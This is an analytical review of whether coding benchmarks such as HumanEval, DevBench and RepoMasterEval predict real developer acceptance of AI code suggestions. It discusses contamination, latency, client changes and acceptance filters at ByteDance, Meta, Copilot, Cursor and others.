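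The researchers examined 1,690 real requests by hand to see what went wrong, all from users who had agreed to share their code. Only 48% were plain continuations at the end of a line. The rest already had code to the right of the cursor, and in about 21% of all requests, a correct answer would have had to change that code.

They attributed 66.3% of the failures to the models' own mistakes, such as wrong variable names, and another 24.4% to the tool using the models in ways they weren't trained for. In the remaining 9.3%, the developer overrode a usable suggestion. The most common mismatch between training and use was a completion request in the middle of a word or symbol. In one case, the extension requested a completion when the developer had typed only the first equals sign of `if a % 2 == 0`. All three models continued with a number, which made the line invalid. One of the offline tests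 cut lines only at spaces, so it could not have included a half-typed word.

These models are old and tiny by current standards, and many of their mistakes are no longer good evidence about today's assistants. But the clues in finished code are part of the benchmark, so they can inflate a newer model's score too.

### A benchmark built from usage records

If artificial tasks are the problem, companies can design benchmarks from records of what users request. Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, did this at Microsoft with a log of more than a billion code completion interactions. They couldn't publish users' code for privacy reasons, so they used the log to decide what kinds of problem to create:

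1. They sampled 50,000 completions, deliberately including many that users had rejected or heavily edited.
2. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of these by situation and type of failure.
3. The team grouped the labels into six categories, such as using a library correctly, continuing a pattern and working from very little context. A category had to account for at least 5% of poorly accepted completions in four or more languages.
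4. Three older language models wrote 2,052 new problems in these categories. Automatic checks and human reviewers reduced them to 1,800, split equally among six programming languages.

DevBench's reviewers rejected many problems for being too tidy, so its code looks more like real work than HumanEval's. But its mix of problems is deliberately different from the mix of requests developers make. Kumarappan and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic benchmark, with equal numbers of problems in each category and extra weight on difficult cases. A model can improve a lot on difficult cases without users noticing much. If these cases make up 10% of requests and a new version raises their acceptance rate from 30% to 40%, overall acceptance rises by one percentage point.

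DevBench also leaves out some of the difficulties in Code4Me's data. Every problem must be solvable from the code shown before and after the gap, and the cursor sits at a natural boundary, such as after an operator. This excludes requests made in the middle of a word and requests that depend on an unseen file.

Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 43.5%. The researchers also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate each completion for relevance and helpfulness without running it. It rated Mistral Medium 3.5 highest, although that model came sixth by pass rate. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between pass rate and Gemini's rating was only about 0.45. Mistral's model solved none of the C# problems, but Gemini gave its C# completions 9.26 out of 10.

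This disagreement matters because the researchers used acceptance data to develop the judge. They adjusted its instructions on 10,000 completions from the log until its scores best separated those that users had accepted unchanged, edited or rejected. On 450 other completions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those of human reviewers. If the judge does predict what developers accept, DevBench's pass rate is a poor guide to acceptance. But the adjustments may instead have led the judge to give high scores to plausible code, including code that doesn't work.

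DevBench shows that usage records can make benchmark tasks more realistic, but not that the resulting scores predict acceptance better. Testing whether they do would require acceptance data for the nine models, and Kumarappan and colleagues did not compare any model's score with its acceptance rate. ByteDance made that comparison for its own models, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* makes it for Copilot's.

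### Contamination

Even a realistic task loses its value if the model has already seen the answer. Contamination means that benchmark problems or their solutions were in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Model developers may collect the benchmark's files along with other public code, or collect web pages that discuss its solutions. They may also train on exercises that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately add its problems to raise the score. A paraphrased or translated problem can contaminate a model, just as an exact copy can.

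*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how much of HumanEval four public base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) had memorised. The researchers gave the models some solved problems and an unsolved one, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out the next problems in the benchmark, which were not in the input. A problem counted as memorised only if the model reproduced both its full description and the official solution. By this standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorised 96.3% of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one solution. The figure was 73.8% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% for DeepSeek's model and 6.7% for Tencent's.

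When the researchers counted every leaked problem as failed, ERNIE's score on HumanEval fell from 100 to 3.66. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since a model that has memorised a solution might also be able to work it out. Memorisation could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the 96-point drop.

Memorised answers don't help a developer whose code is private and new. Suppose one version of an assistant solves 82 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The next version is no more capable but has memorised solutions to 20 of the problems that the old version failed. It now solves 102, and its pass rate rises from 50% to 62%. Developers see suggestions of the same quality, so their acceptance rate doesn't change.

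Contamination is most likely to distort a comparison between two versions of a model when it changes from one version to the next. If both had memorised the same answers, their scores would be too high but the comparison could still be fair. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs of changing contamination in coding agents. The researchers looked for cases on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where a model mentioned rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. An automatic check flagged Kimi-K3 on one of 63 tasks and its successor Kimi-K3.1-Pro on nine.

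A model may also overfit to a benchmark without memorising its answers, which small changes to familiar tasks can expose. On 89 software tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after researchers altered the requirements or the starting code, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may have been somewhat harder, so these drops don't measure overfitting precisely.

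Benchmark builders can reduce contamination, but each method has a drawback. Pan and colleagues use only repositories created in the previous four months, so they have to replace the problems regularly and can't compare new scores with old ones. Kumarappan and colleagues had new problems written and removed 41 that closely resembled existing benchmarks. They then published all 1,800, so later models may train on them. A company can avoid this by keeping its benchmark private, but then outsiders can't check whether the problems resemble what its users ask for.

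## Why correct suggestions are refused and faulty ones accepted

Even a benchmark with realistic tasks and no leaked answers predicts acceptance only if developers accept code because it is correct. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft (2022) tested this by asking 49 professional programmers to judge code that the researchers had already run through unit tests. Each participant saw twelve HumanEval problems, each with its description, its tests, a correct solution written by a person and a solution from one of five models. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the two solutions did the same thing, how useful the model's version would be as a starting point, and how much work it would take to fix.

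| Model's solution | Number of solutions | Rated at least "somewhat useful" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 77 | 75 (97%) |
| Failed the tests | 213 | 90 (42%) |

Programmers almost always found code useful if it passed the tests, but they also found some failing code useful. One failing solution to a counting problem needed only a call to the absolute-value function to pass. Usefulness ratings correlated at 0.94 with effort ratings and at 0.87 with correctness ratings. Participants gave all three ratings one after another, so their general impression of the code may have raised both correlations.

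The 42% is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary sample, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems where a solution failed the tests but looked much like the correct one, or passed but looked different from it. "Somewhat useful" is also a lower standard than acceptance, since only the top rating meant that the programmer would definitely accept the code.

Dibia and colleagues then devised a score that gives partial credit to code that fails. It uses edit similarity, which depends on how many single-character changes would turn the generated code into the reference solution:

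$$\text{Edit-Sim} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character changes}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

$$\text{Combined} = \min(1,\ \text{Pass} + \text{Edit-Sim})$$

Pass is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If the reference solution has 120 characters and the model's code is 12 changes away from it, Edit-Sim is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The combined score for this code is 0.9 if it fails the tests. Any code that passes gets a combined score of 1, however different it looks from the reference.

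The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, compared with 0.61 for the test result alone. That is a 14% stronger correlation, not 14% more correct predictions. The share of variation in usefulness explained rose from about 37% to 49%. The researchers arrived at the formula after looking at the ratings and tested it on the same ratings, so it may do less well on new data.

Partial credit can reverse the ranking of two models. If version A passes 50% of problems and its failures have an average similarity of 0.3, its combined score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If version B passes only 46% but its failures average 0.7, it scores 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.7 = 0.84. Developers might well prefer B despite its lower pass rate, because its mistakes are easier to repair. Dibia and colleagues correlated scores with ratings across individual solutions, so their study does not show whether the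 combined score ranks models better than the pass rate does.

### Correct code at the wrong moment

Unlike the participants in that study, who were considering a solution to a task in front of them, a developer in an editor may not want help at all. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* makes it a design principle that "a correct edit can still be unwanted", so the best response is sometimes no edit.

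*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as they worked with an assistant that offered unrequested improvements to their code. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that came just after a commit, when a developer saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of the offers that came just after they had declined an AI edit. One developer in an earlier round of interviews said that they write code first and prefer to improve it later.

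These situations differed in more than timing, since developers who had just turned down an AI edit may not have wanted another. Developers also counted as engaging with an offer if they opened it, even if they didn't keep the code.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) treats the decision as a trade-off in time. A suggestion costs the developer the time to wait for it and check it. If the developer accepts, it saves the difference between writing the code and editing the suggestion. Showing it therefore saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above

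$$P^* = \frac{\text{checking time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time after rejecting} - \text{editing time after accepting}}$$

Suppose a suggestion takes one second to appear and three to check, and the developer would need 20 seconds to write the code but only four to edit the suggestion. The suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 4/16, or 25%. If the developer is in the middle of a difficult thought and needs nine seconds to check the same suggestion, the threshold rises to 10/16, or about 63%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth showing only in the first case, even though the code is equally correct in both.

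### Predicting acceptance before display

If the developer and the moment matter this much, many decisions should be predictable without judging the code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, using about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. They compared the features of accepted and rejected suggestions, ignoring differences that were statistically significant but very small.

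| Feature | Accepted suggestions, compared with rejected ones |
|---|---|
| Developer's acceptance rate over the past week | Higher |
| Project's acceptance rate over the past week | Higher |
| Developer's average interval between suggestions | Longer |
| Developer's average wait for a suggestion | Longer |
| Project's average amount of code before the cursor | Smaller |
| Editor version | Older |
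| Length of the suggestion itself | No clear difference |
| Wait for the suggestion itself | No clear difference |
| Similarity to the preceding code | No clear difference |

Most of the features that separated the two groups describe the developer or the project. The researchers had no measure of correctness, so this does not show that it is unimportant. They suggest that the most important factor is whether the code matches what the developer intends, which nobody can observe before the developer responds.

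Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the first 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It predicted 97.3% of decisions correctly. The reported results imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would score 50%, the network scored 92.2%. It recognised 86% of the accepted suggestions, so using it as a filter would have hidden the other 14%.

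The editor version was the most useful feature. Without it, accuracy on the balanced test fell to 82.6%. The company would not disclose which model produced each suggestion, but confirmed that newer editor versions tended to come with newer models. Suggestions in later versions were accepted less often. The company attributes this to changes in software libraries after the model's training data was collected, which made the model's code outdated.

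But an editor version also reflects when it was in use, which users had updated and what else had changed in the client. It can therefore help predict acceptance without causing it, and reinstalling an old editor would not necessarily make a developer accept more suggestions. The finding about waiting times has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues infer that developers care more about quality than speed, but the longer waits appear only in averages for each developer and project. Waiting times for individual suggestions showed no clear difference.

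### Speed and timing

Randomised tests at Meta give better evidence about speed, because engineers made its assistant faster without changing the model's training. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reported that acceptance fell as suggestions took longer to appear. Developers were comfortable with a delay of 300 to 500 milliseconds, but not with more than a second. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) describes a series of A/B tests on an assistant available to tens of thousands of Meta's engineers.

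One technical change cut the median delay by 74%. The assistant displayed 13% more suggestions, because fewer arrived after the developer had continued typing, and the acceptance rate rose by 8%. Another change cut the median time to generate a suggestion by 29%. Developers saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more, but the reported acceptance rate fell by 1%. (The two totals imply a fall closer to 7%.) The engineers suspect that the faster system had begun to show suggestions at less promising moments. For example, a developer who has just rejected a suggestion and typed one more character is unlikely to want a new one.

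Both changes made the assistant more responsive, but one raised the acceptance rate and the other lowered it. A company comparing models by acceptance rate could therefore misjudge a new model because it was faster than the old one.

Deliberately delaying suggestions can also raise the acceptance rate. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) followed nine developers through three phases. When the assistant made a suggestion after every keystroke, the developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions. With a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, they accepted 15.4%. The rate reached 18.6% when the pause adapted to whether the developer was writing or debugging and how many suggestions they had recently accepted.

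This fits with Meta's results, because a pause holds suggestions back until the developer stops typing, while Meta's engineers shortened the wait for suggestions the system was already going to make. The evidence is much weaker, though, because the same nine volunteers went through the phases in order, so changes in their work or their familiarity with the tool could explain some of the rise.

The pause also did more than prevent reflexive rejections. In the first phase, developers dismissed 453 of 5,460 suggestions within 0.3 seconds, too fast to read them. Leaving these out would raise the acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Perhaps developers who had paused were more ready to read a suggestion, or the model made better suggestions because the developers had typed more by then.

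### Copilot's client experiments

The team behind Copilot tested changes to the client while keeping the model fixed. Each change affected a different part of how a suggestion reaches the developer:

- **Repeated suggestions.** If a user ignored a completion and moved the cursor, the client could show it again as a next edit suggestion. The team stopped such repeats.
- **Progressive display.** The client normally shows the first useful part of a completion as soon as it arrives and then reveals the rest. The team switched this off for some users.
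- **Decoding draft.** A language model usually writes one token at a time. To save time, the client can guess how the response will begin, and the model checks the whole guess at once. Some users got an older kind of guess that matched the new model's responses less well, which made suggestions 11.44% slower to appear.

The last column of this table is a rough calculation that divides the change in acceptances by the change in suggestions shown. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

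| Client change | Shown per user | Accepted per user | Dismissed per user | Implied acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop repeated suggestions | −5.31%* | −1.53%* | −22.40% | +4% |
| Switch off progressive display | −6.51% | −10.22% | +1.92%* | −4% |
| Use the slower draft | −8.40% | −7.87% | −4.47%* | +1% |

These effects are large compared with what a better model can achieve. At Facebook, training on logged completions instead of finished code raised accepted suggestions by 6.2%, less than Copilot lost with the slower draft. The products differ too much for a precise comparison, but a benchmark would have shown only Facebook's change, because Copilot's model, and therefore its pass rate, was the same in both groups of each test.

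Whether the effect of a client change is visible also depends on the measure used. The slower draft reduced acceptances by about as much as it reduced suggestions shown, so the acceptance rate would hardly have shown the loss. Stopping repeats removed more than a fifth of dismissals with no significant effect on acceptances. None of the three changes significantly affected ARC, but the estimates are uncertain by five to six percentage points either way, so a modest effect is possible.

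The client normally waits 200 milliseconds before showing a suggestion it has already stored. Removing this delay made suggestions appear 8.90% sooner on average but did not significantly improve acceptances, ARC or dismissals, so the team kept the delay.

### Filters and training on users' decisions

Companies also add small models that control whether a suggestion appears. In JetBrains's editors, only 31% of generated completions reached the screen, and users accepted 31% of those, so about nine in ten never entered the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* describes two remedies. A trigger model uses signals such as typing speed to determine whether to call the language model. A filter model also uses information about the finished completion to determine whether to show it.

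The filter raised the acceptance rate without any change to the language model. It also cut the dismissal rate by 37% in Java, but the falls in Python and Kotlin were not statistically significant. The trigger model had smaller effects in a test with about 3,500 users who already had the filter. It raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and cut the dismissal rate by 4.5%, but it also lowered the ratio of completed code by 2.4%. The researchers examined the models' wrong predictions and found that users' decisions often depended on personal preference.

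The trigger model also illustrates why offline tests of such changes can mislead. JetBrains set it to block about 20% of requests, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. The researchers attribute this to users behaving differently once they saw fewer suggestions, which created new opportunities for completion. A test on stored data cannot reproduce that change in behavior, because the recorded users were responding to the old system.

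Cursor built the decision into the language model itself. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, the model that suggests edits in its editor. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The team releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept, and trains the next version on the results. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

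The training method adjusts the model to earn a higher reward. In Jackson and colleagues' simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of acceptance, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by making a suggestion when *p* is above 25%, and by making none when *p* is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible follow-up edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that even a model with perfect knowledge should sometimes suggest nothing, because the code may not contain enough information to determine what the developer will do next.

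The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users seem to have accepted about as many suggestions as before. Withholding a fifth of the old suggestions, all ones that users would have rejected, would produce nearly the same figures without improving the code. Developers would still benefit because they would have fewer useless suggestions to read.

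Every problem in a benchmark like HumanEval calls for an answer, and an empty response fails the tests. A model that has learned to withhold suggestions when it is uncertain could therefore score lower on the benchmark while its acceptance rate rises.

### How client changes hide or imitate a better model

Copilot's team tested the final version of its new model twice against the pair of models it was meant to replace. The benchmark scores were the same both times because the model was the same, but the client was not:

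| Compared with the old models | New model only | New model with four client changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% | −10.06% |
| ARC after 30 seconds | −13.27% | −3.25% (not significant) |
| Accepted suggestions | +2.92% (not significant) | +4.43% (not significant) |

The new model looked worse than the old one in the first test and modestly better in the second. The tests involved different users and periods, and the 10.06% fall in dismissals is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the twelve measures the team reported. But the separate experiment on repeated suggestions shows directly that one of the client changes cut dismissals sharply.

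Keeping the old client does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because engineers had built it around the old models. For instance, its draft was a poor guess at how the new model's responses would begin. A new model can therefore look worse than it is until engineers adapt the client to it.

A better model can also have a lower acceptance rate because it is faster. Suppose the old version of an assistant shows a developer 100 suggestions during pauses and the developer accepts 30. The new version writes better code, so the developer accepts 33 of the same 100. It is also fast enough to show another 40 suggestions while the developer is typing, and the developer accepts four of them. The acceptance rate falls from 30% to 26% (37 of 140), although the developer accepts seven more suggestions.

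The opposite mistake is to credit the model's code for a rise in acceptance that had another cause. GitHub announced a custom Copilot model with a 12% higher acceptance rate and 35% lower latency. The announcement does not separate the effects of better code and lower latency, and Meta's tests show that speed alone can raise acceptance by a similar amount.

A company could separate the effects of a new model and a new client by dividing users among four groups, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new client. This would show how much each change contributes and whether the new model works well only with the new client. But the test needs more users than an ordinary A/B test, and companies change their clients constantly. Copilot's team merged 113 sets of client changes while it developed the two latest models.

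Without such a test, a long record of releases can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. If every new model comes with a faster client and a better filter, pass rate and acceptance will rise together even if developers could not tell the models apart.

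## ByteDance's model versions, where a realistic benchmark rose with acceptance

The strongest published evidence that a benchmark can predict acceptance comes from four successive versions of ByteDance's completion model. Wu and colleagues scored each version on HumanEval and on RepoMasterEval, a benchmark they built, and recorded how often developers accepted its suggestions in Python and TypeScript. Acceptance mostly moved with the RepoMasterEval score, and they report a Spearman correlation of 0.9601 between the two. The HumanEval score was misleading, because it had fallen by 14.8 points by the last version while acceptance had risen in both languages.

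### How RepoMasterEval works

RepoMasterEval has 288 problems, 115 in Python and 173 in TypeScript, from six public repositories that date from 2023. To create a problem, the researchers run a repository's own tests and note which lines the tests execute. They then cut a snippet from those lines, because tests can't check code they never run.

The model receives the code before and after the gap, plus up to five snippets from other files in the repository. A search algorithm chooses the snippets that share the most distinctive words with the code just before the gap. The model's answer counts as correct only if the whole repository still passes its tests.

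A repository's tests may be too weak to catch a wrong answer, so Wu and colleagues strengthened them with mutation testing. This technique introduces small faults into working code, such as a swapped operator or a deleted statement, and checks whether any test fails. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and a test that fails on a mutant is said to "kill" it.

Suppose a shop's code gives free delivery on orders of at least 50, and a mutant changes "at least" to "more than". A test with an order of 80 passes either way, so the mutant survives, but a test with an order of exactly 50 kills it. The researchers added tests, some generated by a language model and some written by hand, to kill surviving mutants. The share of mutants killed rose from 73.6% to 84.5% in Python and from 58% to 68.2% in TypeScript, where almost a third still survived.

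The stricter tests lowered most scores and made them more accurate. DeepSeek-Coder-Base, a public model, fell from 37.6% to 30.6% in TypeScript, so some of its earlier passes were wrong answers. But the order of the six models scored on both sets of tests did not change in either language. Stricter tests could still change the order of versions whose scores are much closer together.

Models also lose points on RepoMasterEval for writing more than the missing code. GPT-4 scored 82.3% on HumanEval but only 22.6% on RepoMasterEval's Python problems, partly because it repeated code from the prompt or added explanations, which caused syntax errors. The version of DeepSeek-Coder trained to follow instructions scored 28 points higher than the base version on HumanEval but 8 points lower on RepoMasterEval's Python problems. In one case, it filled in the missing code correctly and then added two unrequested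 functions. A developer would see such extra code in the editor, so this part of the score is relevant to acceptance.

### Four versions and two benchmarks

Wu and colleagues keep the actual scores and acceptance rates confidential and publish only the changes:

| Measure | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | baseline | +0.8 | −8.9 | −14.8 |
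| Python pass rate | baseline | −0.9 | +6.3 | +5.1 |
| Python acceptance | baseline | −0.1 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| TypeScript pass rate | baseline | +5.2 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| TypeScript acceptance | baseline | +1.2 | +1.7 | +3.9 |

The pass rates here are for RepoMasterEval. The changes appear to be in percentage points, since a fall of 0.9 in Python corresponds to one problem in 115.

The paper describes the figures in its table as differences from the previous version, but its discussion only makes sense if they are differences from version 1.0. The discussion gives the change in Python pass rate as 7.1 points for version 1.2 and −1.1 points for version 1.3. Apart from rounding, these are the gaps between successive versions in the table, from −0.9 to 6.3 and from 6.3 to 5.1.

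On this reading, RepoMasterEval scores moved in the same direction as acceptance in five of the six upgrades (three in each language). In the sixth, from 1.1 to 1.2 in TypeScript, the pass rate stayed the same while acceptance rose by half a point. HumanEval scores moved in the same direction as acceptance in only two. A company that chose the version with the highest HumanEval score would have released 1.1, which had the lowest acceptance of the four versions in Python and the second lowest in TypeScript.

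RepoMasterEval was less useful for predicting how much acceptance would change. From version 1.0 to version 1.3, acceptance rose by about 0.5 points for each point gained in pass rate in TypeScript, but by only 0.2 points in Python.

### Recalculating the correlation

The published changes are enough to recalculate the rank correlation, though not to reproduce 0.9601 exactly. For HumanEval and Python acceptance, the four versions rank 3, 4, 2, 1 by score and 2, 1, 4, 3 by acceptance, with 1 as the lowest. The squared rank differences add up to 18, so rho is 1 − (6 × 18)/(4 × 15) = −0.8. The other values below, none of which appears in the paper, are calculated the same way, with tied values sharing the average of their ranks.

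| Benchmark | Data | Recalculated rho |
|---|---|---|
| RepoMasterEval | Six changes from version 1.0, both languages together | 0.87 |
| RepoMasterEval | The same six changes plus both baselines | 0.95 |
| RepoMasterEval | Six changes from one version to the next | 0.83 |
| RepoMasterEval | Python only, four versions | 1.00 |
| RepoMasterEval | TypeScript only, four versions | 0.95 |
| HumanEval | Python acceptance, four versions | −0.80 |
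| HumanEval | TypeScript acceptance, four versions | −0.80 |

Of the calculations that combine both languages, the one that includes the baselines comes closest to the published figure, but including them makes the agreement look better than it is. The researchers measured every change from the baselines, so both baselines are zero for pass rate and acceptance and are bound to match each other. The published figure might not be a rank correlation. Averaging the two languages' Pearson coefficients gives 0.960, but this could be a coincidence.

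The correlation is high however one calculates it, but the six changes come from only three new models, and with so few versions a high coefficient can easily arise by chance. Wu and colleagues conclude from the small declines in Python that users notice even slight changes in a model. Those declines are about one benchmark problem each and 0.1 or 0.2 points of acceptance, which is too little to support the conclusion.

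### Did the model cause the rise in acceptance?

ByteDance measured acceptance while each version was online, not in a randomised test, so the users, their projects or the client may have changed between measurements. The paper gives the length of the study as one month in one passage and six months in another. Six months is more plausible, since each of the four versions needed nearly a month online, but it also allows more time for such changes.

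In TypeScript, acceptance rose with every release. The version number alone would therefore have predicted the order perfectly, slightly better than RepoMasterEval did.

Comparing the two languages gives better evidence, because a faster client or a change of season should affect Python and TypeScript about equally. From version 1.0 to 1.1, TypeScript gained 6.1 points in pass rate and 1.3 points in acceptance relative to Python. In the next version, it lost 7.2 points in pass rate and 1.0 in acceptance relative to Python, and in the last it gained 4.1 in pass rate and 2.4 in acceptance. All three times, the language that improved more in pass rate also improved more in acceptance. A general upward trend can't explain this, but there are only three comparisons, and a change in the client could affect one language more than the other.

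The researchers also had an interest in the result. Wu and colleagues both built the benchmark and ran the study, and ten of the twelve worked at ByteDance. A company that finds no correlation has less reason to publish, though Copilot's team did publish such a finding. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that, across 20 candidates in A/B tests, no link between offline and online measures was statistically significant after adjustment.

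Pan and colleagues at Alibaba accept ByteDance's result as evidence that a well-designed benchmark can guide product improvement. But they object that RepoMasterEval's problems resemble general code generation more than developers' real requests, and that the benchmark takes a lot of work to update because its tests are written by hand. If the correlation is real, a benchmark may not need to reproduce the exact mix of developers' requests to predict acceptance.

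### Why HumanEval fell

For versions 1.2 and 1.3, ByteDance continued training the model on its internal repositories. This can teach a model a company's own functions, naming habits and libraries, which public code doesn't contain. Meta's *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* likewise says that a model could not make reasonable suggestions for internal code without training on it. But the training can also weaken skills that the new material doesn't exercise, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Internal code gives a model little practice at writing a short Python function from an English description, the task HumanEval tests.

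Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, measured both effects at Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat. They trained six public models on 120,000 of its internal C++ files. They then tested each model 50,000 times, giving it 20 lines from another internal file and asking for the next line. An answer counted only if it matched the original line exactly. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

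| Model | HumanEval before | HumanEval after | Internal code before | Internal code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 26.8% | 18.3% | 21.1% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 31.1% | 29.3% | 23.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 46.3% | 22.0% | 24.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 49.4% | 40.9% | 25.9% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 52.4% | 47.6% | 26.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.2% | 45.7% | 28.0% | 50.5% |

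Every model got better at Tencent's code and worse at HumanEval. On average, exact matches rose from 24.8% to 44.2%, while the HumanEval score fell from 44.7% to 34.0%. Scores for working out what code does fell less, by about 6% in relative terms, and scores for translating between programming languages hardly changed.

Before the extra training, the six models ranked in the same order by HumanEval score as by accuracy on internal code, a rank correlation of 1. After the training, the correlation fell to 0.43. HumanEval became a poor guide to internal accuracy once the models had specialised and no longer differed mainly in general ability.

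Tencent's experiment makes ByteDance's HumanEval reversal plausible but doesn't prove its cause, because it measured accuracy rather than acceptance. Knowledge of ByteDance's internal functions also can't easily explain why the RepoMasterEval score rose too, since that benchmark uses public code. Perhaps the internal repositories gave the model more practice with large projects, which would also help it with public ones.

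A company can also improve an assistant without changing its HumanEval score. When Wang and colleagues added similar snippets from Tencent's code to the models' input, without further training, exact matches rose to 53.8%, more than training achieved. HumanEval problems include no repository to search, so the scores would not reflect this improvement.

### Text matching at Augment and ZTE

RepoMasterEval takes a lot of work because someone has to write and run tests. Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, says a much simpler benchmark predicts acceptance well. *Augment leads on CCEval* (2025) describes the company's modified version of *CrossCodeEval* (2023), a benchmark of completions that depend on code in other files. The standard version has about 10,000 completions from about 1,000 repositories in four languages. An answer is right only if it matches the original text, so there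 are no tests to run.

Augment says it started with more sophisticated benchmarks but found that scores on this benchmark "correlate very well with user acceptance rates". It gives no coefficient, number of versions or acceptance rates, so nobody outside the company can check the claim. The same post advertises Augment's lead on the benchmark, 67% against 50% for GitHub Copilot. It also reports that Copilot's score fell to 30% when the relevant files were not open in the editor, so the score depends heavily on what the client sends the model.

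Augment published figures for one later release, in which the model was also given the developer's recent edits. *Context beats modeling* (Shen and Agrawal, 2025) reports that exact matches on an internal benchmark rose by 3.9%, while the share of edited characters that came from completions rose from 36% to 45%. A single before-and-after comparison can't establish a correlation, and longer suggestions could also have raised the share of characters.

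ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, has published correlations between text matching and acceptance for its own coding assistant. *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,769 completions over about seven weeks. For each day with at least 100 completions, it compared the acceptance rate with how well the suggestions matched the lines developers ended up with. Acceptance had a Pearson correlation of 0.65 with exact match and 0.75 with the number of correct characters before the first mistake.

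The second measure gives a suggestion credit for matching the start of the developer's line. If the developer's line is `total = price * quantity` and the model suggests `total = price + tax`, the first 14 characters match. Liu and colleagues argue that developers read from left to right and often accept a suggestion that begins correctly, then fix the end.

These correlations are weaker evidence about offline benchmarks than they appear, because acceptance itself affects the match. ZTE compared each suggestion with the line as it stood when the developer pressed Enter. If the developer had accepted the suggestion and left it alone, the two were identical, even if the developer would otherwise have written something different. Acceptance can't affect the match in a benchmark with fixed answers. The study also compared days rather than model versions, so it does not show whether a version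 that matches more text will be accepted more often.

The choice of text measure can affect a release decision. When Liu and colleagues changed how they prepared the training data, exact matches in C++ rose from 16.5% to 18.6%, but the average number of correct characters at the start of the output, which tracked acceptance more closely, stayed at 5.2.

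## GitHub Copilot's twenty A/B-tested candidates, where the links were weak or unproven

ByteDance based its correlation on three new model versions and did not randomly assign users to them. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has published a larger and better-controlled comparison. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares the offline scores of 20 candidates with their results in randomised A/B tests on Copilot users. Most of the correlations were weak or changed sign between the two halves of the project. The most encouraging ones were between a benchmark and dismissals rather than acceptance, and none of these was statistically significant after correction for the number of pairs tested.

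### Three models become one

VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) reports more than 61 billion successful model requests in 90 days for Copilot's suggestions in the editor. Before the new model, Copilot used one model to write completions at the cursor, another to make nearby edits and a third to make edits farther away. The client always called the completion model first. Suppose a developer has typed `class Fa` in a program about feeding penguins. The completion model can only add to those letters, so it suggests `FastingPenguin`, although the better edit is to replace `Fa` with `Fish`. A single model could choose between completing the word and replacing it.

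Gong and colleagues merged the models in two phases. In Phase 1, they built a "2-in-1" model for nearby and distant edits and kept the existing completion model in the product. They first trained the 2-in-1 model on 17,454 examples of good responses, then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each editing situation, a grader passed or failed each one, and training made responses like the passing ones more likely. The grader combined fixed rules with another language model's output.

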